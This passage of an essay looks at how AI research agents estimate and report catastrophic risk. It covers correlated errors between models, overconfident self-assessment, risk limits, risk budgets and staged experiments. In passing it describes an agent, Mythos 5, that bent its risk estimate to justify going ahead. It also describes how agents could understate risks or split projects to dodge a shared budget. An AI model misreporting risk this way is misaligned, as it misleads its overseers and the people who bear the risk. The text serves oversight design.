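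A short argument can leave less total risk than a long one, even when its conclusion looks weaker. Suppose P(X given not A) is one in 1,000 and the agent makes errors in 1% of its steps. A 40-step argument that the risk is one in a billion leaves a total risk of about 3.3 in 10,000. A four-step argument that the risk is one in 10,000 leaves only about 1.4 in 10,000, although its stated risk is 100,000 times higher.

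### Why a second copy of the same model adds little

Having a second agent check the safety argument helps less if both agents tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each review misses a serious flaw 1% of the time. If the two reviews fail independently, both will miss the flaw only 0.01% of the time. But if half of the failures are shared, both will miss it about 0.5% of the time, so the second review halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. If every copy of the model shares those failures, even ten reviews by copies will hardly improve on 0.5%.

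Nobody has measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same flaw in a catastrophe assessment, but there is a lot of evidence that models make the same mistakes on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When models graded each other, a grader tended to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

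Newer results also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6%, or about one question in 60. If their errors had been independent, even 15 models that each got half the questions wrong would all have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

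Changing the type of reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI grader and found that the language models also made nearly all of the other grader's confident errors.

AI forecasters' errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions about real events to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean they always erred together. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The contrast is probably too strong, because the human figure comes from a different study and because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models were also about two years old. Still, the three companies' models clearly did not give independent forecasts.

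The Colombian test suggests a better way to use several models. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A laboratory can put an experiment on hold if any reviewer finds a specific flaw, and then look into that flaw, instead of taking a vote on safety. This will produce more false alarms, though a specific objection is usually quicker to check than general unease.

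It also helps to give the reviewers different jobs. Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried something similar with three AI models and 100 programming tasks. When the models simply predicted whether an attempt would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Most of the shared predictions were still wrong, but the more frequent disagreement would have given a reader much more warning that the outcomes were uncertain.

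### How well language models judge their own certainty

An agent could also report its own chance of being wrong, and people could put that figure into the formula. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 90% of the statements it gives a 90% probability should turn out to be true.

The best AI systems have caught up with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports this for the institute's own benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be luck. The professionals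 had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions.

A newer question is whether the agent's own work is reliable. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the models attempted programming tasks, and separate instances of the same models then reviewed the results and estimated the chance that each was correct. Estimates from Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77%, but only 22% of its attempts succeeded. The average was 73% for OpenAI's model, which succeeded 35% of the time, and 61% for Anthropic's, which succeeded 27% of the time.

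Seeing the finished work may even have made the reviewers' judgement worse. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before any work began than after it was finished, although the differences could be due to chance. A plausible-looking solution seems to reassure the reviewer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, and suggests that once an agent has committed to an action, it has an incentive to justify it. Mythos 5's biased reasoning about the internet is consistent with that explanation.

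Models' confidence scores are less precise than a 0–100 scale suggests. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers on that scale. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 more than two-thirds of the time, but only 79% of those answers were correct. We therefore learn very little when an agent like that reports that it is certain an experiment is safe.

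Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, but the volunteer had only a minute for each question, so this is a modest standard. Five models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

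All these self-assessment tests used models from before the summer of 2026, and forecasting has improved quickly since then. Today's agents may be less overconfident, but a laboratory should test its own agent before assuming so.

### The missing evidence on very small probabilities

Almost nothing is known about whether a language model can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Tests of calibration usually group forecasts into ranges, and the lowest range is often everything from 0 to 10%. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the stronger of two models was almost always right in that range. Even if a model had rated all 1,367 events in that test practically impossible and none had happened, the rule of three would show only that such forecasts are wrong less than about one time in 450. Checking forecasts of one in a million would take about three million events.

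The Brier score, the usual method for scoring forecasts, also barely penalizes this kind of mistake. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the forecaster's expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (*p* − *q*)². A forecaster who says one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand has understated the danger a thousandfold, but the expected score is worse by only about 0.000001, too little to notice in a score of 0.103.

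In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to give a range of possible values for things that grow faster and faster and then stop, such as measles outbreaks and housing bubbles. On long-range forecasts, the more capable models did worse because they set the top of the range much too high. Ordinary scores had hidden this problem, and it disappeared when the researchers scored the same forecasts only by whether a value would pass some threshold. One model forecasting Brazilian inflation noted that a currency reform might end it, wrote "But following the trend...", and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

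Those errors show that models' good results on yes-or-no questions are weak evidence of how well they judge extremes. They don't show that models would miss a catastrophe, because the errors were on the side of alarm. But an agent that thinks of a reason a trend might break and then follows the trend anyway could do the same with a long run of safe experiments.

Some researchers have tried panels of simulated experts, in which a language model plays several specialists who comment on each other's estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this by predicting how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. The two leading models they used missed the true success rates by only about 5 percentage points on average, but the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value just 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity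 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts agreed with each other more than human ones did, and warns that their estimates of total risk may be too low. Neither study concerned probabilities near one in a million.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about how likely a model is to produce a certain rare output. That could help somebody estimate how often an agent will do something dangerous, but it can't show whether the agent's opinion about a virus is right.

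### What improves calibration

The most reliable method is to compare an agent's past confidence estimates with what happened and correct for the difference. If an agent is right only 40% of the time when it says it is 80% confident, people can read its "80%" as 40%. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, this kind of correction cut the average gap between stated and actual success for OpenAI's model from 42 percentage points to 1. Telling the model to look for bugs cut it only to 30. For the other two models, telling them to look for bugs seemed to help more, because it lowered their confidence mostly on failed attempts.

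Training can also help. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training a model on real outcomes reduced its calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate program that estimates the chance that an agent succeeded from the record of its whole run, instead of only its final answer. The scale matters a little too, since all the models Dai and Wang tested did better with a scale from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100.

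*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating the length of a forecaster's reasoning as evidence of its quality. A committee that receives 50 pages of safety argument should likewise not count the length in the argument's favor, because each page adds more steps that could be wrong.

All the methods that learn from outcomes need many of them, and catastrophes are too rare to provide enough. Ord and colleagues suggest testing the model behind a risk estimate on the smaller, more common accidents it also predicts. A research agent could forecast spills, failed seals, runs that exceed their limits and cultures that grow faster than expected, and a laboratory would soon have hundreds of results to score. If the agent puts the chance of a spill at 1% and spills happen 10% of the time, nobody should trust its estimate of the chance of an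 epidemic. Good forecasts of spills would be encouraging, but they would not prove that the agent can judge much rarer events.

### How an agent should state its confidence

Three rules follow from this evidence, though nobody has tried them together in a working laboratory.

An agent should name the weakest step in its argument and say what would happen if that step were wrong. This is more useful than a single figure for the whole argument, because a reviewer can check one step. For the Castle Bravo designers, that step might have been the assumption that lithium-7 would not add to the yield. They might not have picked it, so a second reviewer should choose a weakest step independently. If the two choices differ, both steps need checking.

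The agent should also have a floor below which it reports no unaided estimate, meaning one based on its own judgement without a count of natural events or a measured failure rate. The rule of three can set this floor. If people have checked 300 cases in which the agent called something practically impossible, and it was right every time, the floor is 3/300, or 1%. With 3,000 such cases, it is one in 1,000. A floor below one in 1,000 would be hard to justify at present, because that is also the low end of the estimated rate of retractable flaws in published papers. An agent with no checked record should not give a small unaided estimate.

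The floor of one in 1,000 applies only to experiments that screening has flagged and whose catastrophe mechanism nobody has been able to rule out. If an agent reports the risk of such an experiment as "below one in 1,000, and I cannot support a smaller figure", people know that they need better evidence, whereas "one in a billion" would suggest that they can stop looking. Numbers are also safer than phrases such as "very unlikely", because *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that most models were poor at putting likelihoods into words and all of them were poor at describing how uncertain an estimate was.

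Finally, the agent should write down in advance what would change its figure, and change it only for those reasons or other new evidence. This record would make it easy to spot an unjustified revision, such as the one Mythos 5 made when researchers asked why it was going ahead.

For the training program that can start copies of itself on other computers, the agent might report that the weakest step in its safety argument is the claim that the network blocks new connections, and that in its own judgement the chance that the argument is wrong is at least 1%. If the administrator tried to reach an outside machine and failed, the agent would lower that estimate. Before it starts the run, the agent should say how much it would raise the estimate if it found a single unexplained process on another computer.

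## Deciding how small the risk must be

Even when a laboratory has a sound estimate of the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe, someone has to decide how small that chance must be for the experiment to go ahead. When Kent took up this question in 2003, he found no serious attempt to answer it, although physicists were already describing their bounds on the risk as small enough.

### What 2 in 100 million means in lives

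Dar and colleagues bounded the risk from RHIC at 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent thinks that description is wrong, and his argument has four premises.

He first argues that if someone has shown only that the chance of disaster is at most *p*, we should ask whether we would go ahead if it were exactly *p*. This applies even though the true chance is zero if current physics is right, because physicists wanted a bound from nature's record so that nobody would have to rely on theory alone. Anyone who offers the bound as sufficient by itself can't also use the theory to argue that the true risk is lower.

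He then multiplies the bound by the roughly 6 billion people alive at the time to get the expected deaths.

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, tightest bound | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, middle bound | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, weakest bound | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

His third premise is that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. It follows from two standard principles of risk analysis. The first is that people are generally risk averse, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The second is that losing *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad as losing one. A 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is therefore at least as bad as the certain death of 120.

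No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for instance through a radiation leak. So the bound alone did not justify running the collider. Kent does not say RHIC was dangerous, and he leaves open whether the theoretical arguments were good enough.

People may have missed this because they are used to ignoring risks this small when only one person would die. An American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is also roughly 2 in 100 million, and hardly anyone worries about that.

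In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the risk of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error", although a bound of 1 in 10,000 allows 600,000 expected deaths. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and they declined to say in the revised report what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knows of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

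In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses at how such good physicists got confused. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000), or effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but not a 1-in-10,000 chance of one, which would have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. A research agent would make the same mistake if it showed only that a disaster was not likely and reported that it was extremely unlikely.

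### From nuclear waste to one in 10¹⁵

For a stricter standard, Kent looked at British regulators' existing limits for nuclear waste sites. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the annual risk of serious harm to health kept below one in 100,000, with efforts to reduce it further until it fell below one in a million. These figures applied to the people most exposed, usually a few to a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten of them.

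Kent takes this to mean that a risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it is more than one in a million a year. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or one in 10¹⁵ a year. The bound from exploding stars, spread over RHIC's ten years, is about two million times higher than that limit.

The limit falls much further if future lives count. Suppose 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives 100 years. Destroying the planet now would then end or prevent 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁷ lives. That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit becomes one in 10²² a year.

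Kent finds some support for this step in the same British rules, which give future people at least as much protection as people alive now. This support is weaker than it looks, because the rules protect future people from radiation, and it doesn't follow that we lose something if those people are never born. Most of the 10¹⁷ lives are people who would never be born. Kent admits that the step is controversial and offers a test, which is to ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who answers "no" has no reason to demand a risk below one in 10¹⁵.

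### Objections to Kent's limits

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel and helped calculate the bound from exploding stars, rejected this approach. Kent quotes him, from *New Scientist*, as calling it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replies with the argument from risk aversion. To reject it, a critic would have to hold that 6 billion deaths are less than 6 billion times as bad as one, or that society should prefer to gamble with lives, and neither position is attractive. De Rújula would have been right to object to a headline that said RHIC was expected to kill 120 people, because 120 is only an upper limit on the expected deaths.

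Another objection is that Kent counts the possible harm from the research and ignores its benefits. Kent calls this partly fair. The objection doesn't affect the argument about 120 deaths, because a government that refused to accept those deaths would already have considered what the collider was for. It does affect the limit of one in 10¹⁵, because an experiment might have a better chance than that of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives (though it might also lead to a harmful one). But benefits can only justify taking a risk, and the physicists had said the risk was negligible.

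Critics also say that limits this strict would bring science to a halt. Kent replies that nobody has shown this, and that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely. He thinks Brookhaven could have tightened its bounds a great deal with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. He accepts that a few interesting experiments might never happen.

This objection is stronger than Kent allowed, because any safety argument can be wrong. If an argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the total risk stays below one in 10¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below one in 100 billion. Nobody knows how to support a figure like that. Taken literally, the limit would forbid nearly every experiment that has a plausible way of causing a catastrophe, however good the case for its safety.

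A related complaint is that people value other things besides survival and happily take risks for pleasure. Kent replies that human life is the value people share most widely, so public policy has good reason to count it. It also matters that mountaineers, for example, choose their risk and mostly endanger only themselves.

The last objection compares the experiment with natural dangers. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent puts the resulting chance of human extinction at between one in a billion and one in 100 million a year. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural one. Kent rejects the test, though he notes that many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He argues that one risk doesn't justify adding another that we could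 avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. The asteroid risk may also be avoidable, since people may be able to deflect asteroids.

Kent is right about this, and the test also has a problem when there are many experiments. A thousand laboratories could each pass it and together expose the world to a thousand times the risk from asteroids. The bound on RHIC's risk derived from exploding stars, 2 in a billion a year, would have failed the test at its stricter limit of one in a billion.

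Two of these objections therefore still apply to the limit of one in 10¹⁵. The limit leaves out benefits, and no laboratory could show that it had met the limit. None of the objections defeats the simpler argument that a project should not go ahead on the strength of a bound that allows 120 expected deaths.

### Starting with the deaths and working back

Ord and colleagues suggest choosing the acceptable number of expected deaths before looking at the probability. If the limit is *l* deaths and the catastrophe would kill *N* people, the probability must be no more than *l*/*N*. For the LHC they used a limit of 1,000 deaths and a population of 6.5 billion, which gives a maximum probability of about 1.5 in 10 million. The method does not depend on whether people should be risk averse, because a risk is at least as bad as its expected deaths either way.

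| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Limit of 1,000 expected deaths | Limit of 1 | Limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

The order of the steps matters. People who know the estimate before they choose the limit can pick one that the estimate just satisfies.

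Ord and colleagues chose the limit of 1,000 only as an illustration, and it is far too high if 120 certain deaths would have stopped RHIC. A limit of one expected death is much easier to defend, and it is achievable. Two independent safety arguments, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, have a one-in-100-million chance of both being flawed. An experiment that could kill all 8 billion people would then stay within the limit if the chance of disaster, given that both arguments were flawed, was below about 1%. That figure still needs a defence, but people can argue about it sensibly.

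### How the United States assessed gain-of-function research

The most thorough official attempt to weigh a risk of this kind concerned virus research. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH then commissioned Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and Gryphon's draft ran to about a thousand pages. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, reviewed the assessment and wrote a draft report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

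Gryphon mostly compared an accident involving a modified virus with the same accident involving a natural one, rather than estimating how large the risk was. This is a good way to rank experiments, but the NSABB Working Group pointed out that a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large risk may. The result also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. Gryphon compared modified pandemic influenza with the 1918 strain, which is already so dangerous that no modification seemed to make it much worse.

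In one part of the assessment, Gryphon did try to estimate the absolute risk. It knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three had gone unrecorded, these laboratories could set off a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, objected that figures in years can make a risk sound safer than it is. Klotz, who wanted a ban on making the most dangerous of these viruses, used Gryphon's numbers to work out the expected deaths:

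- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 1.5 in 1,000.
- A laboratory as careful as those that handle SARS would have about 3% of that rate, or 4.5 in 100,000.
- About 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic, so one laboratory has a 1.8-in-10-million chance of starting one in a year.
- A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would kill about 90 million people.

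The result is about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year, or 1,640 for ten laboratories over ten years. Gryphon prefers to express the same risk as one pandemic in more than five million years. Klotz observes that no board overseeing research on human volunteers would approve a study expected to kill 16 of them a year.

The comparison is a good one, but the number is uncertain because the three infections were a guess and nobody knows what share of patients the modified viruses would kill. Klotz thought the true figure could be 50 times higher. Other estimates differed by much more. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned alongside the assessment, cites Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby's estimate of between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, who had made one of the disputed viruses, calculated that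 an accident would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. With estimates this far apart, whether an experiment meets any given limit depends on whose assumptions are used.

Gryphon put no numbers on the benefits, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. The NSABB Working Group concluded that a strict calculation was "probably not possible". It recommended extra review for work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and said some studies should not go ahead because their benefits do not justify their risks. It gave no figure for an acceptable risk. The full board met on May 24, 2016, to finalise the recommendations, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016).

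That answer was reasonable for a committee that would see a few proposals a year and could debate each one. It would not work for research agents sorting thousands of experiments, because two agents could interpret "justified by the benefits" in opposite ways and nobody could tell which had broken the rule.

### Whether some probabilities are too small to count

If a research agent weighs risks by multiplying probabilities by deaths, even a ridiculous possibility can determine the decision when the stakes are large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return with an astronomically large reward. The man is almost sure that this is a lie, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. In the same way, anyone could halt the agent's work by describing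 a large enough disaster.

An old remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed doing so below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which such men ignore. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested a principle of avoiding catastrophic risks that applies only above some threshold of probability. As Selgelid says, someone still has to decide where to put the threshold. Under Buffon's, a risk at any of the final RHIC bounds would count as zero, including the bound that allows 60,000 expected deaths.

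Other philosophers think that ignoring small probabilities leads to worse trouble. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome but makes the outcome vastly better. Every trade looks worthwhile, but someone who accepts them all ends up with almost no chance of something unimaginably good, much like the mugger's victim. Stopping partway means turning down a huge improvement because of a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off. Philosophers have not settled which of these uncomfortable options to accept.

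A research agent can dismiss the promise of Pascal's mugger because it has no evidence behind it and no plausible mechanism. The agent can dismiss the idea that dropping a pencil will cause a catastrophe for the same reason. The risk of a laboratory pandemic is different, because every step on the way to one has happened before. When a risk has a plausible mechanism, a threshold for ignoring small risks also fails in practice, because people can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below it.

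### A million experiments at one in a million

Suppose that each experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a laboratory ignores risks of that size. If agents run a million such experiments, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

If each experiment independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after three million experiments is 95%. At the pace of the Ginkgo protein project, five laboratories would pass a million experiments within a year.

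The risks of repeated experiments are not always independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that some catastrophic mechanism is physically possible, and that if it is, the first experiment will trigger it. A million repetitions then carry the same one-in-a-million risk as the first, because either all of them are safe or the first one causes the catastrophe. Laboratory accidents are much closer to independent, since each run is another opportunity to spill something. An agent that treats the risk of a million experiments as the risk of one therefore has to show that the uncertainty is about the laws of nature and not about what might go wrong in a particular run.

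### A shared risk budget

Under a risk budget, someone sets the total risk that all research agents together may create in a year. Each experiment uses up part of the budget, and when it runs out, no more risky experiments can start until the next year. This controls the total even when nobody knows how many experiments there will be, which a limit on each experiment cannot do. Adding the risks of separate experiments is enough to track the total, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not they are independent.

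It makes sense to set the budget in expected deaths, so that it can cover catastrophes of different sizes. Suppose the world's budget is one expected death a year. An experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 100 million people would use a tenth of it, and ten such experiments would use all of it. A single laboratory of the kind Klotz describes would use 16 times the world's budget. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would want a separate and stricter limit on the chance of human extinction, because counting expected deaths gives the last billion deaths the same weight as any other billion.

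Most experiments would use none of the risk budget, because screening clears them or a reviewer rules out the mechanism. The rest would often exceed it. If an agent can establish only that the chance of killing 100 million people is below one in 1,000, it has to count 100,000 expected deaths against the budget. The laboratory would then have to find better evidence, strengthen the containment or choose another experiment. People can also take benefits into account, as Kent's critics wanted, by using the limited budget for the most valuable experiments.

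Agents could cheat by understating the risk of each experiment or by splitting one project into parts too small to record. Someone other than the agent should therefore keep the ledger, add up the risks of related experiments, and enter the risk before the work begins. If thousands of agents share the risk budget, they also need to share the ledger, or each could use the same allowance.

Nobody operates anything like this. The United States does not even add up the risks from its existing laboratories. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the health department's agencies assess the pathogen and the proposed experiment, and can refuse to fund work whose risks they can't reduce. GAO has repeatedly called for a single federal body to determine the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but as of December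 2025 the government had not created such a body.

The total risk can be estimated, but only roughly. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on Gryphon's work for a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this kind causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom, so a regulator could not yet tell whether the world was within a particular risk budget. But even the bottom figure implies 160 expected deaths a year, assuming a pandemic that kills only a million people.

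### Who should set the limit

The limit depends partly on values, which better science will not settle. Selgelid gives an invented example in which avoiding a risky influenza experiment leads to 10 million expected deaths from natural pandemics, and doing it leads to 9.66 million. But doing it also brings a 0.06% chance of killing 2.5 billion people, whereas the worst outcome without it is 100 million deaths. Even if they agree on all these numbers, someone who wants the fewest expected deaths would do the experiment, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would refuse.

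Selgelid thinks the choice in a democracy should reflect the public's attitude to risk, and that people in other countries should have a say too, since a pandemic would cross borders. Kent reaches a similar view from the history of colliders, where managers chose which physicists to ask about the risk, and those physicists applied their own standards. He wants people to agree on limits well before any particular experiment, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in it. He doubts everyone will ever agree on one number, but a government or an international body could still adopt one, as British regulators did for nuclear waste without unanimous support.

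A research agent is a worse choice than the physicists to set the limit. It usually has a task to finish, and it may adjust its estimate of the danger to fit that task, as Mythos 5 did. If it could also choose the limit, it could adjust that too, and this would be harder to catch because no measurement can show that a limit is wrong. A shared budget would also fail if each agent could decide how much of it to use. The people who would bear the risk have not authorized the agent to accept it for them.

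An agent may one day reason about these questions better than any committee. It might notice, for instance, that a limit is delaying a vaccine that would save more lives than the limit does. It should then give its argument and evidence to the people who set the limit, and keep to the limit until they change it. If nobody has given the agent a limit, it should not make one up to proceed with an experiment that screening has flagged.

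## Running an experiment in stages that can be stopped

When an agent cannot show that an experiment is safe enough, it can often change the experiment instead of refusing to run it. For example, it could use a weakened organism or a much smaller amount, so that a wrong judgement does less harm. It can then learn from the result before going further.

### What biologists agreed at Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody could say how dangerous the work was when biologists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end.

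Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) states that containment should be part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". It describes four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required air locks, showers and treatment of all air and waste. Protection would be stricter at first and change as evidence came in.

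The participants expected biological barriers to contain the bacteria better than sealed rooms would. Researchers could use bacteria too delicate to survive in nature and put the new DNA on carriers that could not pass to other bacteria. If bacteria have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting out in a given year, and the weakened strain independently has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving outside, the chance of both is one in a billion.

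That calculation doesn't hold if the strain is hardier than people think, so Berg and colleagues told investigators to test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. They also admitted that early estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", which is a problem for a rule that matches containment to estimated risk. Partly for that reason, they deferred a few experiments altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture if the new DNA could make a harmful product.

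### How staging limits the damage

The 10-litre limit reflects the idea that a larger experiment is usually riskier than a small one of the same kind. A staged experiment makes use of this in four steps:

1. Start at a scale where even a bad result would be tolerable.
2. Write down the predicted result and the stopping rule before starting.
3. Measure the quantity that the catastrophe mechanism depends on.
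4. Move to a larger scale only if the measurement matches the prediction.

Suppose the safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the full experiment would kill a million people if it is. Running the experiment without stages means 1,000 expected deaths. Now suppose a small first stage would kill ten people if the argument is wrong, but would reveal the problem 99% of the time. The expected deaths fall to 0.001 × (10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000), or about ten.

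Nearly all of those ten come from the 1% chance that the first stage misses the problem. Making that stage even smaller would therefore barely help, and it could make the warning harder to see.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A chemical reaction can become dangerous if it produces heat faster than the heat can escape. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much liquid and has only 100 times the surface, so each part of the surface has to shed ten times as much heat. A mixture that stays cool in a flask can therefore overheat violently in a tank. The flask's final temperature may be reassuring, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in the tank. A chemist can calculate that by measuring how quickly the mixture gives off heat.

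### A first stage that was too large

The first trial of a new drug in people is a staged experiment. In 2006 British regulators and an ethics committee approved one for TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. Researchers planned to give four successive groups of volunteers doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, at least 14 days apart, but the trial did not continue past the first group.

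On March 13, staff at a private trials unit in a London hospital gave six healthy men the lowest dose of the drug and two others a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions were ten minutes apart and that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the drug. The first man received it at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m., so nearly all of them had received it before anyone could have felt ill. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, but they all survived.

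An expert group later calculated that the dose would have occupied about 86 to 91% of the drug's targets on T cells, even though it had looked tiny, at one five-hundredth of an amount that had not harmed monkeys. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* estimates 45 to 80%, based on laboratory measurements. By either figure, the first stage was already close to full scale. The planners had measured its size in milligrams, but the danger depended on how many targets the drug occupied.

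A stopping rule is useless if the measurement it depends on arrives after the next dose. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that the company had foreseen this kind of immune reaction and considered the risk low. The company planned blood tests to detect the reaction, but an outside laboratory analysed the samples, so the results came too late to help.

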